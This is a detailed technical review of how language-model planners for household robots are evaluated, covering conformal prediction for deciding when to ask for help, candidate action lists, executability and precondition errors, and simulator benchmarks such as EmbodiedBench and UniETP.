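A poor planner can meet the target by asking more questions. Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen scenarios without the robot, using GPT-3.5, which was biased toward some option letters. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2-L both produced correct plans 87% of the time, but GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of trials and PaLM 2-L in 67%. A planner that always asked would get a perfect planning score if the person always answered correctly. Success with help can't show which planner is better unless the tester also reports the help rate and the accuracy without help.

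The guarantee also requires new situations to resemble the calibration cases. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The intended option passed the threshold in 80% of scenes with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, against a target of 85%. Sampling error on 100 scenes is about 4 percentage points, so the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence that the guarantee failed. Still, a robot that moves to a very different home needs new calibration cases for the guarantee to apply.

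Even in familiar situations, 85% is an average over all cases, including those where a person helped, so the robot can be right less often than that when it acts alone. In a test that emphasised safety, Liang and colleagues found that KnowNo with GPT-4 kept the intended option 84.5% of the time, almost exactly on target. But when it acted without asking, its choice was wrong or overconfident 35% of the time. These errors are the most worrying because nobody has a chance to catch them.

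The person must also answer correctly. When several options are acceptable, the proof requires the person to choose the one the model is most confident in, because the calibration tasks follow that rule. Someone who asks for a soda and picks Sprite when the model favours Coke has made no mistake, but the robot is now following a sequence of steps that the calibration doesn't cover.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the planner may never ask which bowl to use.

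### When no good action is on the list

When a planner writes four bad options, "an option not listed here" lets the robot recover, but the person then does the planning. A tester has to check the planner's lists separately to find out how often they are good enough.

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, had GPT-3.5 write its own options when planning for teams of robots in a simulated home. At each step it wrote four, each giving an action for every robot.

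| Robots in the team | Steps with a valid option on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 10 | 20% |

These percentages estimate the first factor in a successful step, the chance that the candidate set includes a good action. Ordinary multiple-choice tests fix this chance at 100%. Even 95% is low for a long task, because a single robot would have a valid option at all ten steps only about 60% of the time if the steps were independent.

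The teams of three and ten also had more to do than the single robot, so team size may not explain the whole drop. With three robots, writing more than six options didn't help. The list contained a valid option at 52% of steps with six options and at 48% with eight or ten. The extra options probably repeated the same mistakes.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fixed list of options. Their planner, S-ATLAS, combines the robots' skills with the objects in the home to get 28 possible decisions, such as going to the fridge or remaining idle. Choosing for the whole team at once would mean 28 × 28 = 784 combinations for two robots and about 5 × 10²¹ for fifteen. Instead, the robots take turns, and each chooses from the 28 decisions after seeing what the others have chosen.

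With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, S-ATLAS produced correct plans for 94.6% of missions and needed help with 4.4% of decisions. With Llama 2-7B, a weaker model, it needed help with 25%. KnowNo's help rates in the kitchen were much higher, but the two systems' rates aren't directly comparable because the example missions for S-ATLAS name the objects and their destinations, which leaves less to clarify, and each mission contains many decisions.

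Taking turns also reduced the number of questions. With two robots, Llama 3-8B and a 90% target, the help rate was 8%, compared with 30% when the model chose for both robots at once.

Other designers let the model write options but add safeguards. In *SCOUT* (2026), a system for reaching hidden objects, the model proposes which objects to move and in which direction. A program adds a few fallback moves, such as pulling forward the object that blocks the target, in case the model has left out a useful one. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes software that checks whether the robot can make each proposed movement. If none passes, the software sends the reasons to the model, which tries again.

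A check like this removes impossible actions but doesn't detect when a better one is missing. If the planner in the soup kitchen listed only taking the bowl and opening a drawer, both would pass, even though opening the microwave first would be better.

### Asking better questions

KnowNo counts a set of options as correct if it contains the one the person wants, even if the other options make no sense. Liang and colleagues give an example in which someone asks a robot for a soda, and the robot's options are Coke, Sprite and an apple. The robot is right to ask which one the person wants, but it shouldn't offer the apple.

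Liang and colleagues also disagree with Ren and colleagues, who present asking which of the two bowls to microwave as the right response. Liang and colleagues count that question as unnecessary because only the plastic bowl is safe.

The method, introspective planning, gives the model examples of how to reason about such cases. People first mark all the valid options for 400 tasks, and the model explains why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model reasons through the new case before judging its options. It can then list the valid options directly or provide confidences for a conformal threshold.

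The table shows results for GPT-4 on 200 household tasks, with a target of 85% for the two methods that use a threshold.

| | Kept the intended option | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Listed exactly the valid options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective, with threshold | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 58.0% |
| Introspective, direct list | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 93.0% |

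Reasoning first nearly eliminated unnecessary questions. The direct list did best on most measures, although it comes with no guarantee. One likely reason is that equally good options split the model's confidence when it must choose a single letter. If three drinks are equally suitable, each can have a confidence of at most 0.33. A threshold of 0.3 could keep all three, but 0.4 would remove them all. Liang and colleagues tried scoring every possible combination of options instead, but the resulting sets were usually too large to be useful.

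Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduce the number of questions by changing the model itself. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to plan in a text-based grid world with six fixed actions, such as turning left and picking something up. Ordinary training rewards confidence in the right action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty when a wrong action would also pass the threshold δ:

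penalty = max(0, confidence in the strongest wrong action − δ)

The penalty applies only if both the right action and a wrong one score above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the right action scores 0.5 and the wrong one scores 0.4, the penalty is 0.1. If the wrong action falls below 0.3, the penalty disappears and the robot no longer needs to ask. If the right action is below the threshold, training focuses on raising its score first. The threshold changes as the model learns, so the program recalculates it regularly.

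With a 95% target, the results on 400 new missions were:

| | Steps with a question | Correct missions, with help | Missions without any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary training | 12.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| CoFineLLM | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

The untrained model had the highest success rate because it asked for help at every step. Ordinary training caused most of the drop in questions, and the penalty caused the rest. With CoFineLLM, the robot asked at fewer than one step in ten, but half the missions still needed a person at some point.

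On 80 missions with different objects and a smaller grid, CoFineLLM stayed above the 95% target without new calibration cases and asked for help at only 6% of steps. The smaller grid may have made these missions easier, so they are a limited test of whether the guarantee holds when the setting changes.

### Models that do not reveal their probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each letter, which a robot's developers may be unable to get. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes all the leading models as "black-box", meaning that outsiders can't see their internal workings. But conformal prediction can work with other scores, so researchers have looked for scores that need only a model's written output.

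One option is to ask the model for a rating. In *Conf-Gen* (2026), a text-only study, a language model rates how ambiguous a user's question is. Calibration then sets the rating at which a chatbot can stop asking for clarification, so that it has asked enough in a chosen share of cases. Models tend to overstate their confidence when they report it. Calibration can correct for this on average, but if the ratings don't separate clear requests from ambiguous ones, the chatbot will ask unnecessary questions.

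*DROM* (2026), a robot system, compares a request with stored examples for each skill, using numerical representations of their meaning. The calibrated similarity scores help it decide whether one skill is enough or a language model should break the request into steps. It doesn't use the planner's confidence.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), which does not involve robots, ranks the answers by frequency and scores each calibration case by the rank of the correct answer. If the calibrated rank is two, the set always contains the two most common answers. A robot using this score would then ask about the bowls even if the model chose plastic over metal by 19 answers to 1, just as it would if the split were 11 to 9. The paper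 also offers a score that accounts for the frequencies, which could distinguish these cases.

Repeated sampling may never produce the right answer, in which case that answer's score is infinite. With 400 calibration cases and a 15% error target, 60 such cases would make the 341st smallest score infinite, and no threshold could meet the target. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes this limit as a minimum error rate below which no guarantee is meaningful.

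Ren and colleagues had encountered the same problem in a method they compared with KnowNo. That method prompted the model 20 times with different examples, which took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenarios the model never chose the right option. KnowNo avoids infinite scores because "an option not listed here" has its own letter. When all four written steps are wrong, that letter is the right answer, and the model still gives it some probability.

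### Options that come from the controller

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever the planner chooses. The robot's controller generates the options by proposing several possible movements. A world model predicts the result of each movement, and a vision-language model describes that result in words, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The vision-language model then chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above", and a conformal threshold determines which options remain.

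If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the controller can't do the task, so the robot asks for a demonstration and uses it to train the controller. KnowNo can't make this distinction, so it would ask which hole the person wanted and then send the controller an instruction it might not be able to follow.

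When several options are suitable, KnowNo's threshold is designed to keep at least one of them. Yuan and colleagues designed theirs to keep them all, so that the robot doesn't guess at a preference the person hasn't stated. They report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that chose among movements without calibration. Their robot still depends on the world model, because a wrong prediction can make a movement that would fail look like the best option.

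## Whether the chosen action can be carried out

A planner can choose an action that suits the goal but that the robot can't carry out. This happens in four ways, which need different remedies.

| What goes wrong | Example in the soup kitchen |
|---|---|
| A precondition does not hold | The planner chooses "put the bowl in the microwave" while the microwave is closed. |
| The action or object does not exist for this agent | The planner writes "heat the soup on the stove", but the kitchen has no stove. |
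| The words do not identify the object | The planner writes "take the bowl", but the fridge holds a bowl of soup and a bowl of salad. |
| The controller fails | The planner chooses "open the microwave", and the gripper slips off the handle. |

A candidate set can rule out some of these failures. If an engineer lists only the robot's own skills and the objects in the room, the planner cannot choose an action that needs a stove when the room has none. If a program also removes every action whose preconditions do not hold, as some simulators do, the planner cannot choose to put the bowl into a closed microwave either. A high score on such a set is no evidence that the planner would avoid these mistakes when writing its own steps.

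The original soup list was only partly filtered. It contained no stove, but it included putting the bowl in the closed microwave, so it could detect a planner that ignored the need to open the microwave first.

Lists help less with unclear wording and clumsy movement. Numbering the objects "bowl 1" and "bowl 2" makes an instruction unambiguous, but the planner can still pick the salad. A list also can't stop a gripper from slipping. KnowNo's kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, mostly because its controller failed.

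### Plausible plans that do not run

Some of the earliest work on language-model planners found that sensible plans could not always be executed. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked models to write plans for 88 household tasks, such as making breakfast, and tried to run the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions.

"Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners" counted a plan as executable if the VirtualHome simulator could interpret every step and every step's preconditions held. Ten people judged correctness by deciding whether the steps would complete the task. The paper then repeated both measurements after converting each written step into an action that VirtualHome allows.

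| Plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as written | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, converted to allowed actions | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex, as written | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, converted to allowed actions | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| Written by people | 100% | 70.1% |

People rated GPT-3's plans more highly than plans written by humans, although only about one in thirteen of GPT-3's plans would run in the simulator. The human writers had to build their plans from the simulator's actions, which guaranteed that the plans would run but limited what the writers could express.

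Many of the models' steps failed because of their wording. "I first walk to the bedroom" did not match the required format, and "open TV" should have been "switch on TV". The simulator had no action or object matching "microwave the chocolate milk".

To convert the steps, the researchers listed all 47,522 actions that VirtualHome allows. A second language model represented each written step and each allowed action as a list of numbers, and a program chose the closest match. The program then put the converted step back into GPT-3's prompt, so that GPT-3 continued from an allowed action. With this feedback, 73% of GPT-3's converted plans were executable, compared with 40% without it.

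Even a small chance of error at each step makes a long plan likely to fail. GPT-3's original plans averaged 9.7 steps. If every step had the same independent chance of working, a 77% success rate per step would produce the 7.8% figure. The converted plans averaged 7.4 steps, and their 73% figure corresponds to about 96% per step. Their shorter length explains little of the improvement, because at 77% per step only about 14% of plans of that length would run.

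Conversion lowered the correctness ratings partly because some steps had no good equivalent. "Brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" combines several actions, and the program could replace it with only one. Other plans ended too early because the simulator lacked an action or object that the task needed.

Executability also needs a second measure, because a useless plan can still be executable. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, wrote executable plans 39% of the time, five times as often as GPT-3, but most of them ignored the task and repeated the example plan from the prompt.

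In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the models did not see the room. The researchers assumed that each plan referred to one object of each kind and that a controller could perform every allowed action, so ambiguous objects and failed movements could not lower the scores.

### Finding the step that fails

To find out why plans fail, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, tested 18 language models in two household simulators and sorted the failures by cause. In one of their tests, the model received the starting state, the goal and a description of the available actions, and wrote a full sequence. The simulator ran it until an action was impossible. The main causes were:

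- **Missing step.** The plan leaves out an action that would have made a precondition true, such as opening the fridge before taking the bowl.
- **Wrong order.** The plan has the necessary actions in the wrong sequence.
- **Affordance error.** The plan uses an object in a way the object does not allow, such as opening a solid block.
- **Hallucination.** The plan names an object or action that the simulator does not have.

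Missing or misordered steps leave an action's preconditions unmet, while affordance errors and hallucinations involve actions that are not available to the agent. Li and colleagues also recorded unnecessary steps, such as opening a box twice, but did not count a plan as non-executable because of them.

The table shows results from BEHAVIOR, the simulator with the longer tasks, which averaged 14.6 actions.

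| Model | Reached the goal | Executable | Missing step | Wrong order | Affordance | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 42% | 38% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 53% | 36% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 69% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 91% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-4o wrote 47 non-executable plans for the 100 tasks, and 45 of them failed because of a missing or misplaced step. A list of real objects and skills would have prevented at most two of these failures. A program that checked preconditions could have caught nearly all of them.

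The error types also explain a reversal between the simulators. In VirtualHome, o1-preview left out fewer steps than GPT-4o but reached the goal less often, 65% of the time against 72%. It did worse because about 18% of its plans were unreadable to the simulator or named something that did not exist, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. A stricter output format could reduce such errors, but it would not help a planner that leaves out a necessary step, such as opening the fridge.

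Li and colleagues suggest that models overlook preconditions because people rarely mention them, so models learn the obvious steps of a task from text about everyday life less well than the memorable ones. For example, some plans had a seated character walk across the room without standing up first, a step people would usually leave out when describing how to fetch a book.

### Choosing one possible action or listing them all

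Kokel and colleagues' two text-only benchmarks cover the same 13 planning domains. In *ACPBench*, a model picks the one applicable action out of four, while in *ACPBench Hard* it must name every applicable action. For the soup list, the correct answer in *ACPBench Hard* would be A, B and D.

A program compares the model's written list with the full set of applicable actions and scores it 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. Kokel and colleagues limited the number of applicable actions per question, and in 11 of the 13 domains there were always fewer than ten.

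Other questions need more elaborate checking. In one task, the model must name an action that can never become possible. For the one-armed robot, this could be opening the microwave while holding the bowl, which would require its hand to be both full and empty. To check an answer that is not already stored, a program treats the action's preconditions as a goal and searches for a plan that reaches them. If it finds one, the action is possible and the answer is wrong.

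The next table compares Kokel and colleagues' multiple-choice results with their later results for written answers. Only the written version includes the next-action question.

| What the question tests | GPT-4o, multiple choice | GPT-4o, written | o1-preview, multiple choice | o1-preview, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions possible now | 89% | 25% | 95% | 44% |
| Effects of an action | 90% | 78% | 96% | 89% |
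| Facts that can or cannot become true | 77% | 32% | 86% | 66% |
| Actions that can or cannot become possible | 53% | 1% | 85% | 12% |
| Facts every plan must make true | 79% | 29% | 96% | 56% |
| Unnecessary steps in a plan | 81% | 54% | 89% | 46% |
| Whether or where a plan fails | 54% | 62% | 63% | 26% |
| Next action towards the goal | – | 55% | – | 80% |

Models usually did much worse on the written questions, but the size of the drop depends partly on how the answers were marked. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time on yes-or-no questions about whether a single action was possible. A model that made 44 independent judgements at that accuracy would get them all right only 25% of the time, which is GPT-4o's score for complete lists. GPT-4o could therefore have got both scores with the same knowledge of preconditions.

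Kokel and colleagues also tried a more lenient score that gave partial credit for incomplete lists but none for lists with invented actions. This raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57% and that of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, from 10% to 38%. Many of Mixtral's lists therefore contained only possible actions but left some out.

A program that searches through every possible plan may miss the only solution if its list of possible actions is incomplete. But a robot needs only one good action at a time, and a planner that is poor at listing its options can still usually name a good one. On the next-action question, where the answer had to be both possible and useful, o1-preview scored 80%.

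Two details make reasoning models' scores on written answers harder to interpret. When models were asked for the position of the first impossible action in a plan, 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by one. Kokel and colleagues also limited most models to 1,000 tokens of output. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored only 5% on listing possible actions, and the limit may have cut its answers short. However, the GPT OSS models had 4,000 tokens and scored no more than 3%.

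### Later models on the same questions

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the *ACPBench Hard* questions to 11 newer open models and allowed much longer outputs. The question format still made a large difference. On average, the models correctly listed all the possible actions 16% of the time but picked a possible action from four options 79% of the time.

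When allowed to reason first, Qwen3.5-27B listed the possible actions correctly on 39% of questions, slightly below o1-preview's 44%. It was much better at finding where a plan fails, scoring 93% to o1-preview's 26%. It scored only 7% on questions about actions that can never become possible. The researchers tested no proprietary models and nothing larger than 27 billion parameters, so these scores do not show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

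In a statistical model of which questions each language model got right, two abilities explained the results better than one. The first, applying the rules of an action to the current state, improved with model size and with reasoning before answering. The second, working out everything that could eventually happen, barely changed with either. Checking whether a chosen step is possible in the current state depends mostly on the first ability, which is encouraging for planners that choose one step at a time.

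Qwen3.5-27B still had difficulty when it could keep files of the states it had visited and the options it had ruled out. It answered 54% of 800 questions correctly this way, compared with 62% when it only reasoned before answering.

### Acting without looking

A planner that is unsure whether a microwave is open could check before acting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested whether language models do this. They ran 1,800 text-only episodes on 50 tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. The models read each task in ordinary language, while a hidden formal description determined whether each action was possible.

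In the offline tests, the model wrote a complete plan. In the online tests, it acted step by step and could ask for the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the episode. The four models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. The researchers chose models that were not trained to reason at length, because the prompting methods under test were designed for such models.

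GPT-4o did best in both settings, solving 78% of the solvable tasks offline and 40% online. Impossible actions were the main problem, appearing in 89% of the failed offline plans and ending 84% of the failed online episodes.

The online agents checked the state before only 7% of their actions, and in 58% of the episodes where they acted, they never checked it. Their instructions advised them to check when they were unsure. In principle, they should have done at least as well online as offline, because an agent could retrieve the full task description in four requests, write a complete plan and carry it out. The request limit left enough room for every successful offline plan.

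Having the same model review each action in a second call did not help. Impossible actions ended 66% of episodes with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer also rejected so many proposals that 15% of episodes ran out of requests, up from less than 1% without it. The reviewer saw only the history that the planner saw and could not check the state itself.

Ending an episode after one impossible action is strict, because a robot that pulls on a locked door can usually try something else. These results would therefore overstate how often a robot would fail in many homes. The rule makes more sense in the test's hospital setting, where a wrong transfer can do harm before anyone corrects it.

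The models were also poor at recognising impossible tasks. In 360 episodes, they correctly reported only 32 times that no plan existed. More than a third of those 32 reports were for the same task, in which the robot had no gripper free to pick anything up.

### Seeing whether an action is possible

These tests state the facts in words, but a robot has to work out from its cameras whether a door is open or a handle is within reach. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Causal-Plan-Bench, which is made mostly from first-person video. Its executability section has 300 four-option questions. Some are about spatial preconditions, such as whether there is enough room, some are about functional ones, such as whether an object can be opened, and others are about why an action is physically possible at a particular moment.

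| Model | Executability score | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.7% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.3% | – |
| Causal Planner | 48.0% | 26.7% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the models without video could infer almost nothing from the wording. Even with the video, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.3%, which is only 0.28 after correcting for chance, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

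Causal Planner is a small model that Lu and colleagues trained on a million examples made by the same process as the test questions, though from different videos. Training raised its executability score from 38.7% to 48.0%. Its lead of less than two points over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance, since the test has only 300 questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and answers, and two experts reviewed each one. Their review makes outright errors less likely, but the format limits what the scores mean. The clips show actions that somebody performed, so a model has to identify what makes an action possible but never has to reject an impossible one. A planner could also fail to name the relevant precondition and still avoid the action in practice, or name it and then fail to apply it when planning. Lu and colleagues did not test whether higher scores lead to fewer failures on a robot.

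### Checking preconditions outside the planner

If another program can check every precondition, the planner does not have to. *On the Roles of LLMs in Planning* (2024) describes a system that first computes which actions have their preconditions met, then uses a language model to select among them. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the language model is part of a larger system in which external checkers verify correctness. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues likewise recommend that a program block impossible actions before an agent can attempt them.

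Their offline results give a rough idea of how much a checker could help. When GPT-4o answered directly, 62.5% of its plans for solvable tasks were executable and 57.5% reached the goal, so 92% of its executable plans succeeded. If a checker made every plan executable and the same proportion succeeded, the success rate would rise from 57.5% to 92%. This is probably too optimistic, because the plans that were already executable may have been for easier tasks. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, only 56% of executable plans succeeded, so a checker would leave many more failures.

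With complete rules and accurate information about the room, a checker can remove two of the four kinds of failure. It can reject an action that uses the closed microwave, because a precondition does not hold, and one that uses a stove, because the kitchen has none. It cannot determine which bowl the planner meant if the robot could take either, and it cannot stop the gripper from slipping. It would also allow possible but wasteful actions, such as taking the soup first.

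Language models are not yet a dependable source of the rules a checker needs to decide whether an action can be carried out. Li and colleagues asked models to write the preconditions and effects of household actions, then compared these with rules written by experts. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored 61 in BEHAVIOR and 47 in VirtualHome. Models did especially badly on relations such as holding an object, and GPT-4o scored under 8 in VirtualHome on the category that includes them. Without a rule about what is in a one-armed robot's hand, a checker would miss mistakes such as trying to pick up an object when the hand is already full.

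Huang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when Qwen3.5-27B wrote a program to answer each *ACPBench Hard* question. Its accuracy on listing possible actions fell from 39% to 28%. The program worked through the possibilities correctly in 325 of 1,040 cases, and the final answer was right in all 325. Most of the other programs failed because the model had mistranslated the problem. A checker is therefore most useful when an engineer writes and tests the rules, which is practical for a robot with a few dozen fixed skills.

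Even with perfect rules, the checker needs accurate facts. If the robot's vision system reports that the closed microwave is open, the checker will approve putting the bowl inside. The low scores on Causal-Plan-Bench suggest that a general vision-language model is a risky source of such facts. A sensor on the microwave door would be more reliable, but few household objects have one.

A checker also changes which planner is better to use. Suppose two planners each choose A, the best action on the soup list, 70% of the time. The first makes most of its mistakes by choosing C, the impossible action, and the second never chooses C.

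| | A (best) | B (two wasted actions) | C (impossible) | D (one wasted action) | A, once a checker removes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First planner | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 88% |
| Second planner | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 70% |

If the first planner's other preferences stay in proportion, removing C raises its accuracy to 88% but does not improve the second planner's. Both have the same selection accuracy on the original list, so a developer who plans to add a checker needs to know which wrong options each planner chose.

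## Action lists in simulators

In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each action the planner chooses, and the planner has to continue from the result. In many of these tests, the planner chooses every action from a list, which is far longer than the list of answers in a multiple-choice question. If the list has 200 actions and one is right, guessing succeeds 0.5% of the time, so the score needs little correction for chance. The score can still depend heavily on whether the list includes actions that would fail at that moment, and on how much the planner can learn about the room from it.

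Three benchmarks for household tasks present their actions differently. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) has the language model score a list of skills by likelihood. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the planner a numbered list of actions. *UniETP* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner types of action, such as "open", and the planner fills in the object.

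| Benchmark | Length of the list | Includes actions that would fail now? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoTa-Bench | 214 skills in one simulator, about 352 in the other | Yes | Nothing directly, because the planner does not see it |
| EmbodiedBench | 171–298 actions in one simulator, 70 in the other | Yes | In the first simulator, that there are several copies of an object |
| UniETP | 32 or 38 action types, for scenes with about 210 objects | Yes | Between the names of the rooms and the name of every object |

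### Scoring a list the planner does not see

LoTa-Bench runs in VirtualHome and in AI2-THOR, a simulator with realistic images of indoor scenes. The AI2-THOR list has 214 skills, such as "find an apple" and "open the fridge". These are all the skills that appear in the reference solutions to the training tasks. For VirtualHome, Choi and colleagues built a separate list for each home by combining every action with every suitable object.

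The model chooses one skill after another, as in SayCan. Scoring hundreds of skills separately at each step is slow, so the model builds its answer one token at a time, and a program blocks any token that doesn't lead to a skill on the list. In a VirtualHome test with a small model, this cut the running time from 27 hours to 1.5 hours.

The shortcut can change which skill the model chooses. Suppose the model gives "open" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "take" 0.4. After "open", it gives "the microwave" 0.4 and two other objects 0.3 each, while "the bowl" is certain to follow "take". Taking the bowl is the most probable skill, at 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, compared with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for opening the microwave. But the shortcut picks "open" first, then "the microwave". Opening the microwave is the right answer to the soup question, but with some other probabilities the shortcut would choose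 the wrong skill.

The planner receives the instruction, some worked examples and its own earlier steps, but not the action list or any view of the room. The VirtualHome list still rules out objects the home doesn't have, but the AI2-THOR list can't, because it is the same for every scene.

The planner still made most of its mistakes when it was restricted to real skills. Choi and colleagues sorted 162 failures by GPT-3 in AI2-THOR and found that 60% came from choosing the wrong action or object, such as picking up a tomato instead of slicing it. Another 13% came from failing to account for where objects were, such as trying to grab one inside a closed drawer.

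Choi and colleagues couldn't restrict which tokens GPT-4 generated, so they put the action list in its prompt and had it write a whole plan at once. GPT-4 completed 40% of the AI2-THOR tasks, compared with 21% for GPT-3, but 34% of the VirtualHome subgoals, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Both the model and the method changed, so these results can't show whether seeing the list helps.

### Showing a numbered list

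EmbodiedBench runs one set of household tasks in AI2-THOR and a second in Habitat, another home simulator. The planner sees an image and a numbered list of actions, and replies with the numbers of one or more actions to carry out.

The prompt explains when each action works. For example, the robot can pick something up only if it is nearby, its hand is empty and the object isn't in a closed container. The list of actions is not filtered by these conditions, so it includes actions that would fail. In Habitat, 33 of the 70 actions pick something up and 11 put something down. When the robot's hand is empty, all 11 put-down actions would fail. When its hand is full, all 33 pick-up actions would fail, which is almost half the list.

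Yang and colleagues examined 60 failed AI2-THOR runs by GPT-4o and found that 22% of its errors were invalid actions and 23% were missing steps. The simulator reports when an action fails and often why. Without this feedback, GPT-4o's success rate on the basic tasks fell by 10 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8.

In AI2-THOR, the action "Find an apple" takes the robot straight to an apple, even one it has never seen, and entries such as "Apple_2" and "Apple_3" show that there are several. A plain "find" entry is weaker evidence that the object is there, because the published example list includes a bathtub, a bed and a fridge, which are unlikely to share a room. Habitat's shorter list leaves the planner more to do. It names the same objects for every home, and the robot can travel only to furniture, so it has to search for objects.

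Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without images.

| Tasks | Actions on the list | Success with images | Success without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, AI2-THOR | 171–298 | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| Household tasks, Habitat | 70 | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Navigation, AI2-THOR | 8 | 57.7% | 17.4% |

The navigation list is by far the shortest, but its actions are movements such as "move forward by 0.25" and name no objects. The planner therefore needs the camera to know where to go. In the household tasks, the actions name the objects and the simulator handles the route, and GPT-4o did about as well without images. The written feedback may also have helped, so the action list may not fully explain this result. Either way, a high score on these household tasks is poor evidence that a planner can use a camera.

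### Filling in the object

UniETP combines AI2-THOR, VirtualHome, Habitat and BEHAVIOR under one set of actions. Its scenes average 7 rooms and 210 objects, which is too many to list every possible action. One action type that takes two objects, such as heating one thing with another, would have 210 × 209 = 43,890 entries, nearly all of them nonsensical. The planner therefore writes an action type and its objects, such as "heat" with a potato and a microwave.

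Many of the combinations a planner can write would fail, and the simulator reports whether each one worked. When Xu and colleagues withheld this report from Qwen3.6-27B, its success rate in the easiest mode fell from 66% to 48%. When they removed only the explanation of why an action failed, the average stayed at 66%.

Xu and colleagues point out that a list with a "go to" action for every object also reveals to the planner what the scene contains. If the list includes "go to the apple", it reveals that there is an apple before the robot has looked for one. They control how much information the planner has by testing it in three modes.

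| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names given at the start | Rooms, furniture and movable objects | Rooms and furniture | Rooms |
| Where the robot can jump to | Any of these | Rooms and furniture | Rooms |
| Combined actions, such as heating | Yes | No | No |
| How the planner picks out an object | By its label | By its label | By drawing a box around it in the image |
| Labelled boxes around visible objects | Yes | Yes | No |
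| Action types | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Limit on steps | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Limit on failed actions | 10 | 10 | 30 |

In M1, the robot already knows where everything in the home is. In M2 it has a map of the furniture, and in M3 it knows only the rooms. Heating food in M1 is a single action that includes opening the microwave, so a soup task wouldn't show whether the planner knows to open the door before taking the bowl.

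The benchmark has 536 tasks. Xu and colleagues ran M3 only on the basic ones, which have a single condition, such as an object being open at the end.

| Model | All tasks, M1 | All tasks, M2 | Basic tasks, M1 | Basic tasks, M2 | Basic tasks, M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 27% | 90% | 45% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 35% | 98% | 55% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 33% | 98% | 52% | 26% |
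| Qwen3.6-27B | 66% | 21% | 86% | 45% | – |

All four models lost at least 38 percentage points between M1 and M2 across all tasks, but it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the change in actions. M2 removes the combined actions and the ability to jump to movable objects, but it also gives the planner less information because it no longer names the movable objects at the start.

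Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 18 points in AI2-THOR and 18 in VirtualHome, but 43 in Habitat and 64 in BEHAVIOR. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger drops mainly to the larger scenes, where the robot has to search several rooms for small objects. Many M2 runs also reached the step limit, typically because the robot hadn't found everything it needed. Searching therefore probably explains much of the loss in Habitat and BEHAVIOR. The 18-point drops don't show how much the combined actions helped, because the smaller scenes also require some searching and the tasks differ between simulators.

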